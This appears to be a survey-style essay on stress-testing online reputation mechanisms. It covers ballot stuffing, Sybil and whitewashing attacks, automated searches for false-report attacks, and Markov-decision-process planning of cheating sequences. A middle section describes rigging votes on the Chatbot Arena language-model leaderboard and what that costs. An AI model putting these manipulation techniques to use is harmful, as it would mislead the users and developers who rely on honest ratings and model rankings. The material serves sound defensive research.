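# Stress-testing reputation mechanisms with attackers that adapt as the mechanism adapts

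## How reputation mechanisms work and how they are attacked

A reputation mechanism is a rule that turns reports about past behaviour into scores that others use to decide whom to trust. Auction sites such as eBay were among the first websites to run one. Buyer and seller rate each other after a sale, and later traders look at the ratings before they send money to a stranger. The ratings partly substitute for a contract when a lawsuit would cost more than the goods. Researchers have since proposed similar mechanisms for keeping fake files out of file-sharing networks and for identifying good contributions to Wikipedia.

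A good score is worth money, so some people try to get one without behaving well. They can read the rules, experiment, and switch to another trick when the last one stops being profitable. A stress test of a reputation mechanism is a search for damaging attacks on that particular mechanism, rather than a run through a fixed list of known ones. In some versions, the designer also changes the mechanism in response to the attacks found. The attacks such a search can try depend on the mechanism's parts and on how people already abuse them.

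### What goes in and what comes out

In *COMPARS*, Choo, Jiang and Yu describe a reputation system as having five components. Consumers look for a service and providers offer it, and one party can be both. Feedback is a set of reports, each recording which consumer received which service from which provider, when, and with what rating. The trust function, which is the reputation mechanism in the narrow sense, uses this feedback to compute a party's score. The last component is the set of actions participants can take, such as listing a service, serving a customer well or badly, posting a rating or opening an account.

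The set of actions matters most for security because it determines what an attacker can do. Many shopping sites accept a rating only from someone who bought the item, while many rating sites have no way to verify a purchase. Some services ask for a credit card to open an account, and others let anyone open one. The same reputation formula may therefore resist attack on one site and be nearly worthless on another.

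*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) gives a party with $a$ good and $b$ bad reports the score $(a+1)/(a+b+2)$. This is the expected value of a beta distribution, the usual statistical description of an unknown success rate after $a$ successes and $b$ failures, if every rate seemed equally likely at the start. A party with no reports scores 0.5, and one with nine good reports and one bad report scores 10/12, or about 0.83.

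The basic formula gives every report equal weight, regardless of its age or the price of the item sold. Jøsang and Ismail let a site give more weight to feedback on expensive sales and apply a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks the old counts each time a new report arrives. Without forgetting, a seller with 98 good reports drops from 0.99 to 0.98 after one bad report. With a factor of 0.9, the count of good reports for a seller with a long honest record levels off at 10, for a score of 0.92, and one bad report lowers that to 0.83. But bad reports fade as fast as good ones, which helps a seller who plans to cheat occasionally.

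*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) weights each member's opinions by that member's own reputation. Each member $i$ of a file-sharing network takes the number of good downloads it had from member $j$, subtracts the bad ones, sets a negative result to zero, and divides by the total over all members. The result $c_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s trust that goes to $j$. Since a member's shares add up to one, no member can give out unlimited trust. A member's global score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the giver's global score. Because the scores depend on each other, the network repeats the calculation until they settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulation with 1,000 members. A member's score is also the fraction of time a random walker would spend there if it moved between members with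 probabilities given by the trust shares. A ring of malicious members who trust only each other would trap the walker, so at each step there is a fixed chance $w$ that it jumps to one of a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders. The update becomes $t_j \leftarrow (1-w)\sum_i c_{ij}t_i + w\,p_j$, where $p_j$ is positive only for pre-trusted members. The defence fails if a pre-trusted member belongs to the ring.

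### The main attacks

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) sorts attacks by whether they raise the attacker's own score, lower someone else's, repair a damaged one, or combine several of these. It also includes denial of service, which stops the network from computing scores and is mostly an infrastructure problem. The beta score is enough to show how the other attacks work.

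Ballot stuffing means posting false good reports. Five of them raise the seller with nine good reports and one bad from 0.83 to 0.88. Bad-mouthing means posting false bad reports, and it moves the score much further. Five of them lower the same seller to 10/17, or 0.59. A designer can rule out bad-mouthing by ignoring negative reports, but then, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, honest members can't warn others about someone who is stuffing ballots. Making the score more sensitive to bad reports stops cheats sooner but also makes it easier for a small gang to ruin an honest trader.

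False reports need reporters, and a Sybil attack supplies them: one party acts through many identities. EigenTrust shows a use for these that involves no ratings at all. To give newcomers a chance, the network directs 10% of downloads to members whose score is zero. Kamvar and colleagues note that someone with thousands of accounts would own nearly all of that pool, could send one bad file from each account and discard it, and would crowd out honest newcomers as well. They suggest a puzzle at sign-up to make accounts costly. (Theorists have also worked out which scoring rules resist extra identities by construction.)

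Whitewashing means dropping a bad reputation by starting again under a new identity. An account with two good and four bad reports has a beta score of 3/8, or 0.375, while a new account has 0.5, so the owner can get a better score by switching accounts without behaving any better. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, recount the case of a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. After the group found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and later another group, where she claimed to be dying of AIDS. Treating newcomers badly until they have earned trust discourages whitewashing but also penalizes honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that in their model of a large population with free name changes and occasional mistakes, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than distrusting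 all newcomers does.

Collusion is coordination among several parties who look independent. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 US dollars, but the buyer grew suspicious before the sale went through. Two of the men had built up good ratings, partly by rating each other favourably and partly by making honest sales. Colluders can also take turns. In an oscillation attack, as Hoffman and colleagues describe it, one team behaves well and props up the scores of a second team that cheats. When the second team's scores fall too low to be useful, the teams swap roles.

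The honest sales before the painting are an example of building trust and then exploiting it. A cheat can also repeat this cycle. Salehi-Abari and White, in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, study a con-man who cooperates until his score reaches some threshold, cheats once, then cooperates until he is back at the threshold and can cheat again. With the beta score, he needs at least $4b+3$ good reports to stand at 0.8 after $b$ bad ones, so he must make four more honest deals for each further fraud, however many times he has cheated before. Suppose all sales are of equal size, and a seller earns a quarter of the price from an honest sale and the whole price from an undelivered one. Over five sales, the con-man then earns twice the price of one sale, while an honest seller earns 1.25 times that price.

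Salehi-Abari and White prove that an attacker can exploit beta-type models indefinitely by alternating honest deals with cheating, even without knowing the models' parameters. He can do the same against a model by Yu and Singh, whatever its parameters, if he knows them. Their own scheme, AER, makes the number of honest deals needed per cycle grow without limit, so no fixed cycle of cheating works forever. This result covers only that pattern of behaviour and does not address a con-man who also changes his name.

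The remaining attack exploits the delay in detecting fraud, so it needs no false reports or careful calculation. A buyer usually pays first and discovers the fraud only when the parcel fails to arrive. Until then, the seller's score doesn't reflect the fraud, and he can cheat anyone else who buys from him.

### What motivated cheaters earned

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated several of these attacks in a marketplace and measured how profitable they were. The market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers: 250 honest sellers, 250 who cheated at random on half their sales, and 250 who followed the attack under study. All sellers charged the same price for the same product, and a quarter of the price was profit. A cheating seller shipped nothing and kept the full price, so someone who always cheated needed only a quarter of an honest seller's sales to earn the same profit.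 Buyers discovered a fraud 14 days after paying. They always reported truthfully, and in the systems that used reports, every buyer could see all the others' reports. This favored the mechanisms, because they did not have to deal with lying raters.

They tested five mechanisms:

- Tran and Cohen's system, in which each buyer learns by trial and error from its own purchases only.
- The beta system, with all buyers' reports pooled.
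- TRAVOS, which also uses the beta distribution but has a buyer ask others only when its own experience is too thin, and discounts informants who were wrong before.
- Yu and Singh's system, which keeps evidence of dishonesty apart from mere lack of evidence and gathers opinions through chains of neighbours.
- Basic Trunits, an earlier design by Kerr and Cohen themselves, in which a seller must put up "trust units" in proportion to the value of each sale and loses them by cheating.

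The attacks were short scripts. In proliferation, a seller opens many accounts and lists the same goods under each. He delivers what he sells but crowds out other sellers, because a buyer who picks at random among nine of his offers and one honest offer will choose him nine times in ten. In the reputation-lag attack, he trades honestly for 45 days, cheats for 15, then abandons his accounts and opens new ones. In re-entry, he skips the honest phase, so he can advertise every product in the market, including those he could never supply. In value imbalance, he is honest on small sales and cheats on large ones, while keeping a minimum ratio of honest to dishonest deals. The last test ran all of these except proliferation side by side under separate accounts.

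The table shows the average cheater's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's over the second half of a 1,000-day run. A value above 100 means that cheating (or, for proliferation, flooding the market) was more profitable than honest selling.

| Mechanism | Random cheating | Proliferation | Reputation lag | Re-entry | Value imbalance | Several at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
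| Tran and Cohen | 121.9 | 332.2 | 138.7 | 5,573.4 | 146.3 | 6,765.1 |
| Beta | 62.9 | 307.3 | 59.2 | 229.0 | 126.2 | 288.3 |
| TRAVOS | 57.6 | 318.0 | 73.8 | 310.0 | 225.1 | 613.0 |
| Yu and Singh | 82.4 | 491.8 | 269.7 | 263.4 | 199.9 | 723.4 |
| Basic Trunits | 0.0 | 520.6 | 101.2 | 291.7 | 35.3 | 577.7 |

In the column for random cheating, four of the five mechanisms appear to work and Basic Trunits looks close to perfect, but Basic Trunits does worst of all against proliferation. TRAVOS does slightly better than the beta system in the random test and worse in every other column. Kerr and Cohen attribute the worse results to its caution about other people's reports. That caution helps when raters lie, but here it delayed true warnings.

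Random cheaters make an easy test because they fit the mechanism's central assumption. The beta formula estimates a fixed but unknown rate of honesty, and a seller who flips a coin before each sale has exactly that. A motivated attacker has no fixed rate, because he is honest only while it helps him.

Adding a few smarter attacks to the test list can still miss a serious weakness. The beta system held out well against the reputation-lag attack (59.2), apparently because buyers had found reliable sellers by the time the cheats returned under new names. A designer who stopped testing there would have concluded that the system was safe against delayed feedback and name changes. But the re-entry attack, which is the same except that it skips the honest phase, earned 229. It worked partly because the cheats flooded the market with offers they did not intend to honour, which kept buyers from finding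 the honest sellers.

The attackers also did not need to know the reputation formula, so hiding it would not have helped. In the combined test, a seller opened accounts for several attacks. The accounts whose attacks failed sat idle at no cost, and the others made money.

The exact multiples deserve some caution. Each comes from a single run, although Kerr and Cohen report that results varied little between runs. Market conditions also favored the attackers, since two thirds of the sellers were dishonest in some way, new accounts were free, and honest sellers regularly left while dishonest ones stayed. Tran and Cohen's system, which produced the most extreme figures, was not designed for a market with that much turnover. On the other hand, the attackers used untuned, round-number settings, so better-tuned attacks might well have earned more. Kerr and Cohen also point out that while a successful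 attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one doesn't rule it out, because a different script or different settings might succeed.

### Three kinds of test

The most common kind of test uses fixed attacks: the designer lists some ways to cheat, runs each against the mechanism and reports the damage. Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust this way, with some care. When 40% of members were malicious and organised in a ring, about 87% of downloads were fake without the mechanism and about 10% with it. Malicious members who sometimes served real files did better, raising the share of fake downloads to as much as 28% when half their files were real. The designers then tried a division of labour, in which some members served only real files and passed the trust they earned to others who served only fakes. To place 5,000 fake files, the attackers now had to supply about 400 real ones, compared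 with more than 1,000 under the previous strategy. Each new strategy did more harm or required fewer real files than the one before, and the tests ended when the designers ran out of ideas. They discussed the Sybil attack through the newcomers' pool but did not simulate it. Kerr and Cohen's experiment also used fixed attacks, which they scripted by hand in advance, though they tried much harder than usual to choose damaging ones.

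A fixed list of attacks is also a poor way to compare two mechanisms. A mechanism may resist one attack but be vulnerable to another, so the choice of attacks can determine which mechanism looks better. Choo and colleagues argue that a fair comparison sets one mechanism's worst case against the other's, and these will probably involve different attacks.

One way to test a reputation mechanism is to hold it fixed while a program searches for attacks against it. The tester specifies the actions an attacker may take and what counts as gain, and the program looks for the sequence of actions that gains the most. In game theory, the strategy that gains the most against a fixed opponent is called a best response, and the gain from it is the mechanism's exploitability. The program usually cannot find the true best response, because the outcome depends on many other users who behave partly at random,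 so it returns the attack with the highest gain it found. The mechanism's true exploitability is at least that high and may be higher, so a low result may mean either that the mechanism is sound or that the search was weak.

In the third kind of test, called co-evolution, the mechanism changes as well. The designer or a second program adjusts it to stop the attacks found so far, then the search starts again on the new version, and the cycle repeats. Of the three kinds, this one is closest to what happens on a real site, where operators patch the rules and cheats look for the next gap. It is also the only one that produces an improved mechanism as part of the test. However, its results are harder to interpret, because the attacks collected along the way targeted earlier versions and so are not direct evidence about the final one.

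## The space of attacks and searching it for the most damaging one

The attack space is the set of all attack strategies that a test allows. If the tester lets the attacker post ratings but not open accounts, the space contains no strategy that uses new accounts, so even an exhaustive search will not find one.

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, shows how much a test's result can depend on which attacks it includes. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits scores for all the models to all the votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes over 129 models to simulate cheating. The obvious way to promote a model is to learn to recognise its answers and vote for it whenever it appears. This is slow because the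 site has more than 190 models, so any one of them appears in about 1% of comparisons. An attacker may need more than 10,000 comparisons to move the model up one place. A tester who allowed only this strategy might conclude that a daily limit on votes makes the leaderboard safe.

Min and colleagues also let the attacker vote strategically on pairs that don't include his model. Because the site fits all the scores together, a vote between any two models can shift a third model's score. When the attacker could use these votes, a few hundred were enough to improve a model's rank, and in one longer simulation a model rose 15 places.

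An attacker can also raise a model's standing on a leaderboard without false votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes doing so by choosing the language of the prompts or by nominating particular other models for inclusion. Blocking bots may help against false votes, but for these two attacks the paper proposes grouping the prompts and changing the formula that combines the votes. A site that tested only false votes could put all its effort into blocking bots and leave the other two attacks unaddressed.

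### Attacks made of false reports

Güneş, Tran-Thanh and Norman (2019), in *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems*, turned the search for attacks on reputation mechanisms into an optimisation problem. They took the idea from fuzz testing, in which a program tries many inputs on software to find some that make it fail. In their setting, witnesses report on providers, and a decision maker uses the reports to rank the providers. The attacker is one of the providers.

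An attack is a set of false reports added to the evidence. The attacker can't delete or change genuine reports. His power, $\rho$, is the number of reports he can add, and he can add them only through witnesses he controls, such as those he has bribed or impersonated. The false reports can be about anyone and can be good or bad, so the space includes ballot stuffing, bad-mouthing and every mixture of the two. The tester therefore doesn't have to work out the most damaging mixture in advance.

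The search also needs a goal. Güneş and colleagues maximise the number of places the attacker gains in the ranking rather than his trust score, because a higher score is of little use if he still ranks below the same rivals.

One example has five providers and five witnesses. The attacker is third with a score of 0.62, behind rivals on 0.63 and 0.72. He controls three of the witnesses and has a power of 5, which lets him place five reports. In the attack that the method found, one witness posts a good report about him, another posts a bad report about the provider in second place, and the third posts three bad reports about the leader. His own score rises only to 0.63, but his rivals drop to 0.59 and 0.62, which puts him first. An attacker who cared only about his own score would have used all five reports to praise himself. If each had added 0.01, as the first did, he would have reached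 0.67 and come second.

Whether rank is the right goal depends on how people use the scores. Choo and colleagues note that one consumer may accept any provider above a certain score, while another deals only with the top-ranked ones. The first consumer looks at the attacker's raw score and not his rank, and an attacker who climbs from twelfth place to tenth may still gain nothing from the second. Their framework lets the tester set other goals, such as reaching a given profit in the shortest time or pushing down a competitor. Converting a gain of two places into money requires a model of the buyers, so the results of Güneş and colleagues are not directly comparable with the profits Kerr and Cohen measured.

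### How many attacks there are

Suppose the attacker controls two witnesses in a market with 20 providers, and each report is either good or bad. A false report then has $2 \times 20 \times 2 = 80$ possible forms, which one can picture as 80 cells. If the order of reports doesn't matter, an attack of power 10 is a way of placing ten identical balls in these cells. To count the ways, line up the ten balls with 79 dividers between the cells, and choose which 10 of the 89 positions hold balls:

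$$\binom{10+80-1}{10}=\binom{89}{10}\approx 5.1\times 10^{12}$$

Even a small market with only ten false reports has about five trillion possible attacks. A computer that tried a thousand per second would need about 160 years to try them all.

The formula printed in the paper gives a different number because it has the number of cells in the lower position, where the number of reports (or the number of cells minus one) should be. The result is $\binom{89}{80}$, or about 0.64 trillion, an eighth of the correct count. For example, five reports can go into two cells in six ways, but the printed formula gives 15. *Strategic and Adaptive Behaviours in Trust Systems* (Güneş, 2021), a doctoral thesis that extends the paper, lists those six ways and states the general rule correctly, but repeats the error when applying the rule to attacks. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because the search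 ran in a much smaller space.

To get that smaller space, Güneş and colleagues require each witness in an attack to post all of his false reports about a single provider. Their count also assumes that all of a witness's reports carry the same rating. Two witnesses can divide ten reports in nine ways if each posts at least one. Each witness has 40 combinations of provider and rating to choose from, so there are $9 \times 40 \times 40 = 14{,}400$ attacks. If the attacker can also choose his two witnesses from 20, there are 190 pairs and about 2.7 million attacks.

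They justify the restriction by arguing that a real attacker's main decision is which witnesses to use, since bribing or impersonating one may be costly. But the restriction removes almost all of the original space, including some attacks that look practical. A witness can no longer both praise the attacker and criticise a rival. With two witnesses, no attack can affect the reports on more than two providers, so the three-way attack in the example above would be impossible.

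### What the search found

Güneş and colleagues attacked five mechanisms in simulated markets with 20 providers and 20 witnesses, two of whom the attacker controlled. The mechanisms were EigenTrust; TRAVOS, which discounts witnesses who were wrong before; a version of the beta system that discards reports too far from the majority; HABIT, which compares witnesses' opinions across providers to work out how to use each witness's reports; and a plain average with no defence against liars. For each condition they generated 3,000 markets, and in each market the search tried 1% of the reduced space and kept the most damaging attack it found.

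The attacker gained at least two places on average against every mechanism, and EigenTrust and TRAVOS were significantly more vulnerable than the rest. Attackers with more power gained more places. When each witness had made six or more observations of a provider, the attacker gained fewer places against HABIT and the plain average than against the other three mechanisms, even though those three have some protection against bad evidence and the plain average has none.

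However, the simulated markets probably made the attacker's job easier. Each of the other witnesses had a randomly drawn tendency to pass on or reverse good and bad experiences, and across many witnesses these tendencies roughly cancel out. Good providers would then score only slightly better than bad ones, so a few false reports could reorder them. A market with mostly honest witnesses would spread the scores out more and might be harder to manipulate. The two-place gain is good evidence that the search works, but weaker evidence about how these mechanisms would perform on a real site.

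The most successful attacks combined reports about the attacker with reports about a rival. Depending on the mechanism, this kind of attack was the best one found in 1,460 to 2,138 of the 3,000 markets, and it also brought the largest gains. It makes up slightly less than a tenth of the reduced space, so it didn't win just by being common. Pure self-promotion, or ballot stuffing, usually came second, although it accounts for only one attack in 1,600. A short random search can easily miss attacks this rare, so these counts may understate how often ballot stuffing is the best choice.

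People listing possible attacks would probably miss a few of the winning ones. Against the filtered beta system, the best attack in 20 markets consisted only of bad reports about the attacker himself. In the thesis, Güneş suggests that the filter is responsible. It treats reports as suspect when they differ too much from the rest, so extra bad reports may make a provider look more like the others and change which reports the filter throws out. The gains were small, but they give the designer a reason to check the filter.

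### Why random sampling did so well

Güneş and colleagues compared two ways of searching. Monte Carlo sampling draws attacks at random, tries each on the mechanism and keeps the best. Hierarchical sampling estimates where the good attacks are by arranging all the attacks along a line, dividing the line into regions and recording the average gain in each. It then concentrates on the promising regions and divides them further. Both methods are black-box searches, meaning they need only the ranking that results from an attack and not the formula behind it.

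Random sampling did at least as well as hierarchical sampling against all five mechanisms, and significantly better against the filtered beta system, EigenTrust and TRAVOS. Hierarchical sampling works only if neighbouring attacks on the line bring similar gains, so that one good attack is a sign of others nearby. Güneş and colleagues conclude that the space of attacks has little structure of this kind.

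The numbering of the attacks in the thesis may be part of the problem. The procedure steps through one witness's possible targets while the other witness's reports stay the same, so the next attack may concern a different provider or have the opposite rating. For example, praise for the attacker can come right before praise for a rival. Two attacks that differ by a single report can also be far apart in the numbering. The damage might vary more smoothly from one attack to the next if the search changed one report at a time. In *Tuning Evidence-Based Trust Models*, Staab and Engel search attack strategies with a genetic algorithm, which builds new candidates by altering and combining earlier ones.

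Rank is also hard to search on, because it changes only when one provider overtakes another. An attack that brings a provider close to overtaking a rival gets the same result as one that does nothing. Min and colleagues avoided this problem on Chatbot Arena by maximising the gap between the target's score and the score of the model one place above it. This gap changes a little with every vote, so the attacker can tell whether he is getting closer. Güneş offers another explanation for the poor result. In this account, hierarchical sampling aims for good gains throughout the search, so it uses many of its trials near attacks it has already found, whereas a tester needs only the single best attack, however badly the other trials went.

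Güneş chose the 1% figure after seeing the average gain level off as the search went on, and acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee an optimal attack. (How much a search of 1% can prove is a question about coverage.)

### What the attacker knows and pays

The attacker in these experiments sees all the evidence, knows which mechanism the decision maker uses, and pays nothing for his witnesses. The first two advantages let him work out the result of any attack before he carries it out. Güneş and colleagues admit that a real attacker would be less certain, but argue that a designer should plan for the worst case.

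Information about a reputation mechanism can leak, and an attacker can work with only part of it. Min and colleagues designed one strategy for an attacker who has the full record of past votes and another for one who sees only the published scores. The second attacker estimates the effect of a vote with the updating rule used for chess ratings.

The assumption that witnesses cost the attacker nothing is harder to defend, because it gives a site that accepts reviews only from buyers the same test result as an open site with the same formula. Güneş and colleagues note that the tester could include costs in the attacker's objective, but they did not do so.

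*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) measures attacks by what they cost the attacker. The total is the one-time cost of training a detector to recognise the target model plus the cost of all the attacker's actions, which may have to be spread over many accounts. Without defences, attacking a leaderboard like Chatbot Arena's costs about 440 US dollars, nearly all of it for the detector. The paper then evaluates each defence by how much it raises that cost. A site owner can compare a cost in dollars with what a higher rank is worth to an attacker, which is not possible with an average gain of two places.

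### Later tests with scripts, new accounts and real reviews

For the thesis, Güneş compared the search with two simple scripts that used the same number of false reports. In one, a random witness praised the attacker; in the other, a random witness criticised a random higher-ranked rival. The search did significantly better than the scripts against EigenTrust, TRAVOS and the filtered beta system. It had no clear advantage against the plain average and HABIT, so a designer testing either mechanism could have learned about as much from the two scripts.

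In another experiment, Güneş changed the attack space by letting the attacker create new witnesses instead of working through ones who already had a record. This made no difference for the plain average, the filtered beta system or HABIT. Existing witnesses were more useful against TRAVOS, but new ones worked much better against EigenTrust. One likely reason is that an established witness has already divided a fixed amount of trust among many providers, while a new account can give all of its trust to the attacker, provided that the mechanism gives newcomers any weight. The 2019 test had already rated EigenTrust as one of the two weakest mechanisms, but it still understated the problem because even an exhaustive search of the original space could not have found these better attacks.

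Güneş also tried the method on Yelp restaurant reviews from ten cities in the United States and Canada. Each market had 20 restaurants, and the attacker could add five reports. There were 200 to 500 witnesses, most of whom had written only one or two reviews. The search covered 0.01% of the space. It took more than four hours on average, compared with 20 seconds in the simulated markets, because it had to recalculate the ranking for every attack it tried.

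TRAVOS, one of the two weakest mechanisms in the simulation, was now the hardest to attack, with an average gain of only 0.35 places. Güneş suspects that this apparent strength came from poor estimates of trust. Nobody knows the true quality of the restaurants in the Yelp data, so there was no way to tune the mechanism's settings or check its accuracy. Rank gain needs to be reported with a measure of accuracy, because a mechanism that ignored every review would be impossible to manipulate with reviews but would also be useless.

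Throughout this work, all the false reports arrive together and their order makes no difference. The attacker does not sell anything, wait for news of a fraud to spread or abandon an account. The full space for two witnesses and ten reports contains about five trillion attacks, but it includes none of Kerr and Cohen's scripted attacks, because those use sales, listings and changes of account and need no false reports.

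## Attackers that plan or learn a sequence of actions

A seller who cheats keeps the whole price, but he may lose customers later because of the bad report. Whether the fraud is profitable depends on his record so far, how many sales he still expects to make and how quickly other buyers learn of it. The same mix of honest and dishonest deals can earn him a lot or very little, depending on the sequence in which he makes them.

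Kerr and Cohen scripted the order of actions by hand, with 45 honest days followed by 15 days of cheating. A program can instead work out the order itself, by planning or by trial and error. Both approaches usually model the attacker's problem as a Markov decision process.

### A small market solved by hand

A Markov decision process has four parts. A state contains everything about the present that matters for the future. The actions are the choices available to the decision maker in that state. The transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward $r(s,a)$ is what the decision maker receives immediately for taking that action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

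For example, a new seller has a beta score of $(a+1)/(a+b+2)$, where $a$ is his number of good reports and $b$ his number of bad ones. The price is 1, an honest sale earns him 0.25, and a fraud earns him 1. One buyer arrives per round and buys if the score is at least 0.5, which is exactly a newcomer's score. The seller can therefore trade as long as he has at least as many good reports as bad ones. Buyers report truthfully and immediately. The state consists of $a$, $b$ and the number of rounds left.

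Let $V_n(s)$ be the most he can still earn from state $s$ with $n$ rounds left. Then $V_0=0$ and

$$V_n(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big]$$

The calculation runs backwards from the last round:

- With one round left, he has no future custom to lose, so he cheats. $V_1$ is 1 if he can trade and 0 if he can't.
- With two rounds left and no reports, honesty earns 0.25 now and 1 in the last round, for 1.25. Cheating earns 1 now, but his score falls to 1/3 and nobody buys again. He should be honest.
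- With two rounds left and one good report, cheating earns 1 and leaves him at 0.5, where he can cheat once more, for a total of 2. Honesty earns only 1.25, so he should cheat.
- With three rounds left and no reports, honesty earns 0.25 and leads to the state worth 2, for 2.25. Cheating earns 1 and ends his career.

The best plan over three rounds is to serve the first buyer and defraud the other two. It earns 2.25, compared with 0.75 for a seller who is always honest and 1 for one who cheats at the first chance. Over 100 rounds, the best plan is 50 honest sales and 50 frauds, which earns 62.5, while always trading honestly earns 25.

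In this example the outcome of each action is certain. Suppose instead that buyers fail to report a fraud with probability $q$. A newcomer with two rounds left who cheats now expects to gain $1+q$, because with probability $q$ his record stays clean and he can cheat again. Once $q$ exceeds 0.25, this is more than the 1.25 he would gain by being honest first. The worst attack on the same formula then changes from building up trust to cheating immediately.

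So far the seller has been able to see his own record. If buyers warn their friends privately, he can't tell whether a fraud has hurt him. A partially observable Markov decision process models this case by hiding the state and giving the attacker only observations that depend on it, such as whether the next order comes in. He plans from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. If $q$ is 0.4, then after one fraud he gives a probability of 0.4 to a clean record and 0.6 to a bad report, and if a new order comes in, he learns that the record is clean. The probabilities in a belief can take any value between 0 and 1, so these problems are usually much harder to solve than ones whose states can be listed in a table of counts.

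### Letting a program check every plan

A computer can do the same calculation for larger markets. *Quantitative verification of beta reputation system using PRISM probabilistic model checker* (Bidgoly and Torkladani, 2013) applied this idea to the beta score with a probabilistic model checker. This type of program works out the states a described system can reach and computes the probabilities or expected rewards of interest.

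Bidgoly and Torkladani (2014), in *Modelling and Quantitative Verification of Reputation Systems Against Malicious Attackers*, turned this into a general method. The tester models the reputation mechanism, the honest users and an attacker who tries to maximise his reward. In the example above, these models would be the beta formula, the buyers' threshold and reporting habits, and the seller's two actions with their payoffs. Together they form a Markov decision process. The tester can fix the attacker's choices in advance to see what a known attack achieves, or leave them open and have the program find the worst possible attack, which can be one that nobody had listed. Bidgoly and Torkladani used the method to compare the beta score with eBay's mechanism.

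The survey *Robustness Verification of Trust Systems* (2014) contrasts verification with simulation, which checks only the runs the tester carries out. Verification covers every run the model allows, so its results are exact for that model.

Bidgoly and Torkladani (2016), in *Modeling and quantitative verification of trust systems against malicious attackers*, moved to the partially observable version and added dishonest recommendations. This version suits systems in which each party keeps its own opinion of the others, since an attacker normally can't read those opinions. They applied it to Subjective Logic, which represents opinions as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and to the REGRET trust model. They also suggested using the method to adjust a mechanism's parameters.

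*Benchmarking reputation systems* (Bidgoly and Torkladani, 2016) defines a quantitative measure of robustness based on verification and uses it to rank and classify several well-known systems. Each system is tested against basic attacks and against the worst attack. Bidgoly and Torkladani's main conclusion is that robustness depends partly on the environment, not just on the reputation formula, which limits how far anyone can rely on such a ranking. They therefore use the results to indicate which environments suit which classes of systems and attacks. In the small market, for example, a change in how often buyers report fraud changed the best attack, although the formula stayed the same.

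### How large the state space gets

Exact planning is practical when many histories lead to the same state. Over 100 rounds, there are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible sequences of honest and dishonest sales. But the beta score depends only on the totals, and there are 5,151 pairs of totals $(a,b)$ with $a+b\le 100$. The program needs to solve each pair only once for each number of rounds left.

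A forgetting factor removes this advantage. If the mechanism multiplies old counts by 0.9 with each new report, a fraud last week and a fraud last month leave different records. Every sequence of 30 reports then ends with a different pair of counts, so more than a billion records are possible after 30 sales. A tester can merge similar records by rounding the counts, but the resulting plan is exact only for the rounded mechanism.

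Mechanisms that use every member's opinion of every other member have far more states. EigenTrust, which weights each member's opinions by that member's own score, needs a record for every ordered pair of members, or 9,900 records for 100 members. If each record could only be empty, good or bad, there would be $3^{9900}$ states, a number with 4,724 digits.

Earlier verification methods had limits besides size. *Model checking of robustness properties in trust and reputation systems* (Ghasempouri and Torkladani, 2020) argues that they could not handle enough different trust formulas, or could not express all the properties a tester might want to check. It proposes a broader framework that also uses model checking.

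### An attack that exact planning found

Kwiatkowska, Parker and Simaitis, in *Strategic Analysis of Trust Models for User-Centric Networks*, used exact planning on a scheme that other researchers had proposed for networks whose users share services such as an internet connection. The attacker here is a customer who would rather not pay. Each provider holds a trust value for him, a whole number from 0 to 10 that starts at 5. A payment raises it by one, and a failure to pay lowers it. Before accepting a request, provider $i$ computes

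$$T_i=\alpha\,\text{trust}_i+(1-\alpha)\,\text{recs}_i$$

where $\text{recs}_i$ is the average of the other providers' trust values. The provider accepts if $T_i$ is at least 5. Trusted customers also pay less, with prices running from 10 down to 2.

With three providers there are $11^3=1{,}331$ combinations of trust values. The model also tracks the services received and the stage of each deal, but remains small enough to solve. Kwiatkowska and colleagues asked for the largest expected number of unpaid services that the customer could get out of a given total. The answers for 20 services were:

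| Weight on own experience ($\alpha$) | Penalty for not paying | Unpaid services out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 points | 14 |
| 0.8 | 1 point | 11 |
| 0.8 | 2 points | 8 |
| 0.8 | back to 0 | 3 |

The problem in the top row is more serious than the number 14 suggests, because once the customer has paid for enough services to build up providers' trust in him, he can take any number of later ones for free. With $\alpha=0.5$, recommendations can add at most $0.5\times10=5$ points, which is the whole acceptance threshold. A provider that he never pays may therefore trust him at 0 and still accept his requests because the others recommend him. With $\alpha=0.8$, recommendations can add only 2 points, so this attack fails.

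The number of services he must pay for grows with the number of providers, so the attack is practical only in small networks. It also requires providers who have never dealt with the customer to share their starting trust value of 5.

The program found a smaller flaw in the prices, which let a customer get four services for the cost of two by making all his payments to one provider and taking only unpaid services from the others. Kwiatkowska and colleagues then let the providers choose when to share their trust values, and used the program to plan for them too. They extracted a simple rule from the plan, in which a provider shares its trust value only when it is lower than the other providers' values. This rule removed the discount and did as well as the computed plan.

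Kwiatkowska and colleagues argue that problems found in a small network, such as their one with three providers, can carry over to larger ones. They acknowledge that such detailed modelling may not scale. Ten providers would give about 26 billion combinations of trust values.

A fully solved model can also leave out an opportunity open to a real attacker. The original model was solved exactly, but only for a customer who finishes with one provider before approaching the next. PRISM's *Trust Models for User-Centric Networks* extends the model so that he can deal with several at once. He gets more unpaid services this way, because he can default on several providers before they can warn each other.

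### Cheating before the news arrives

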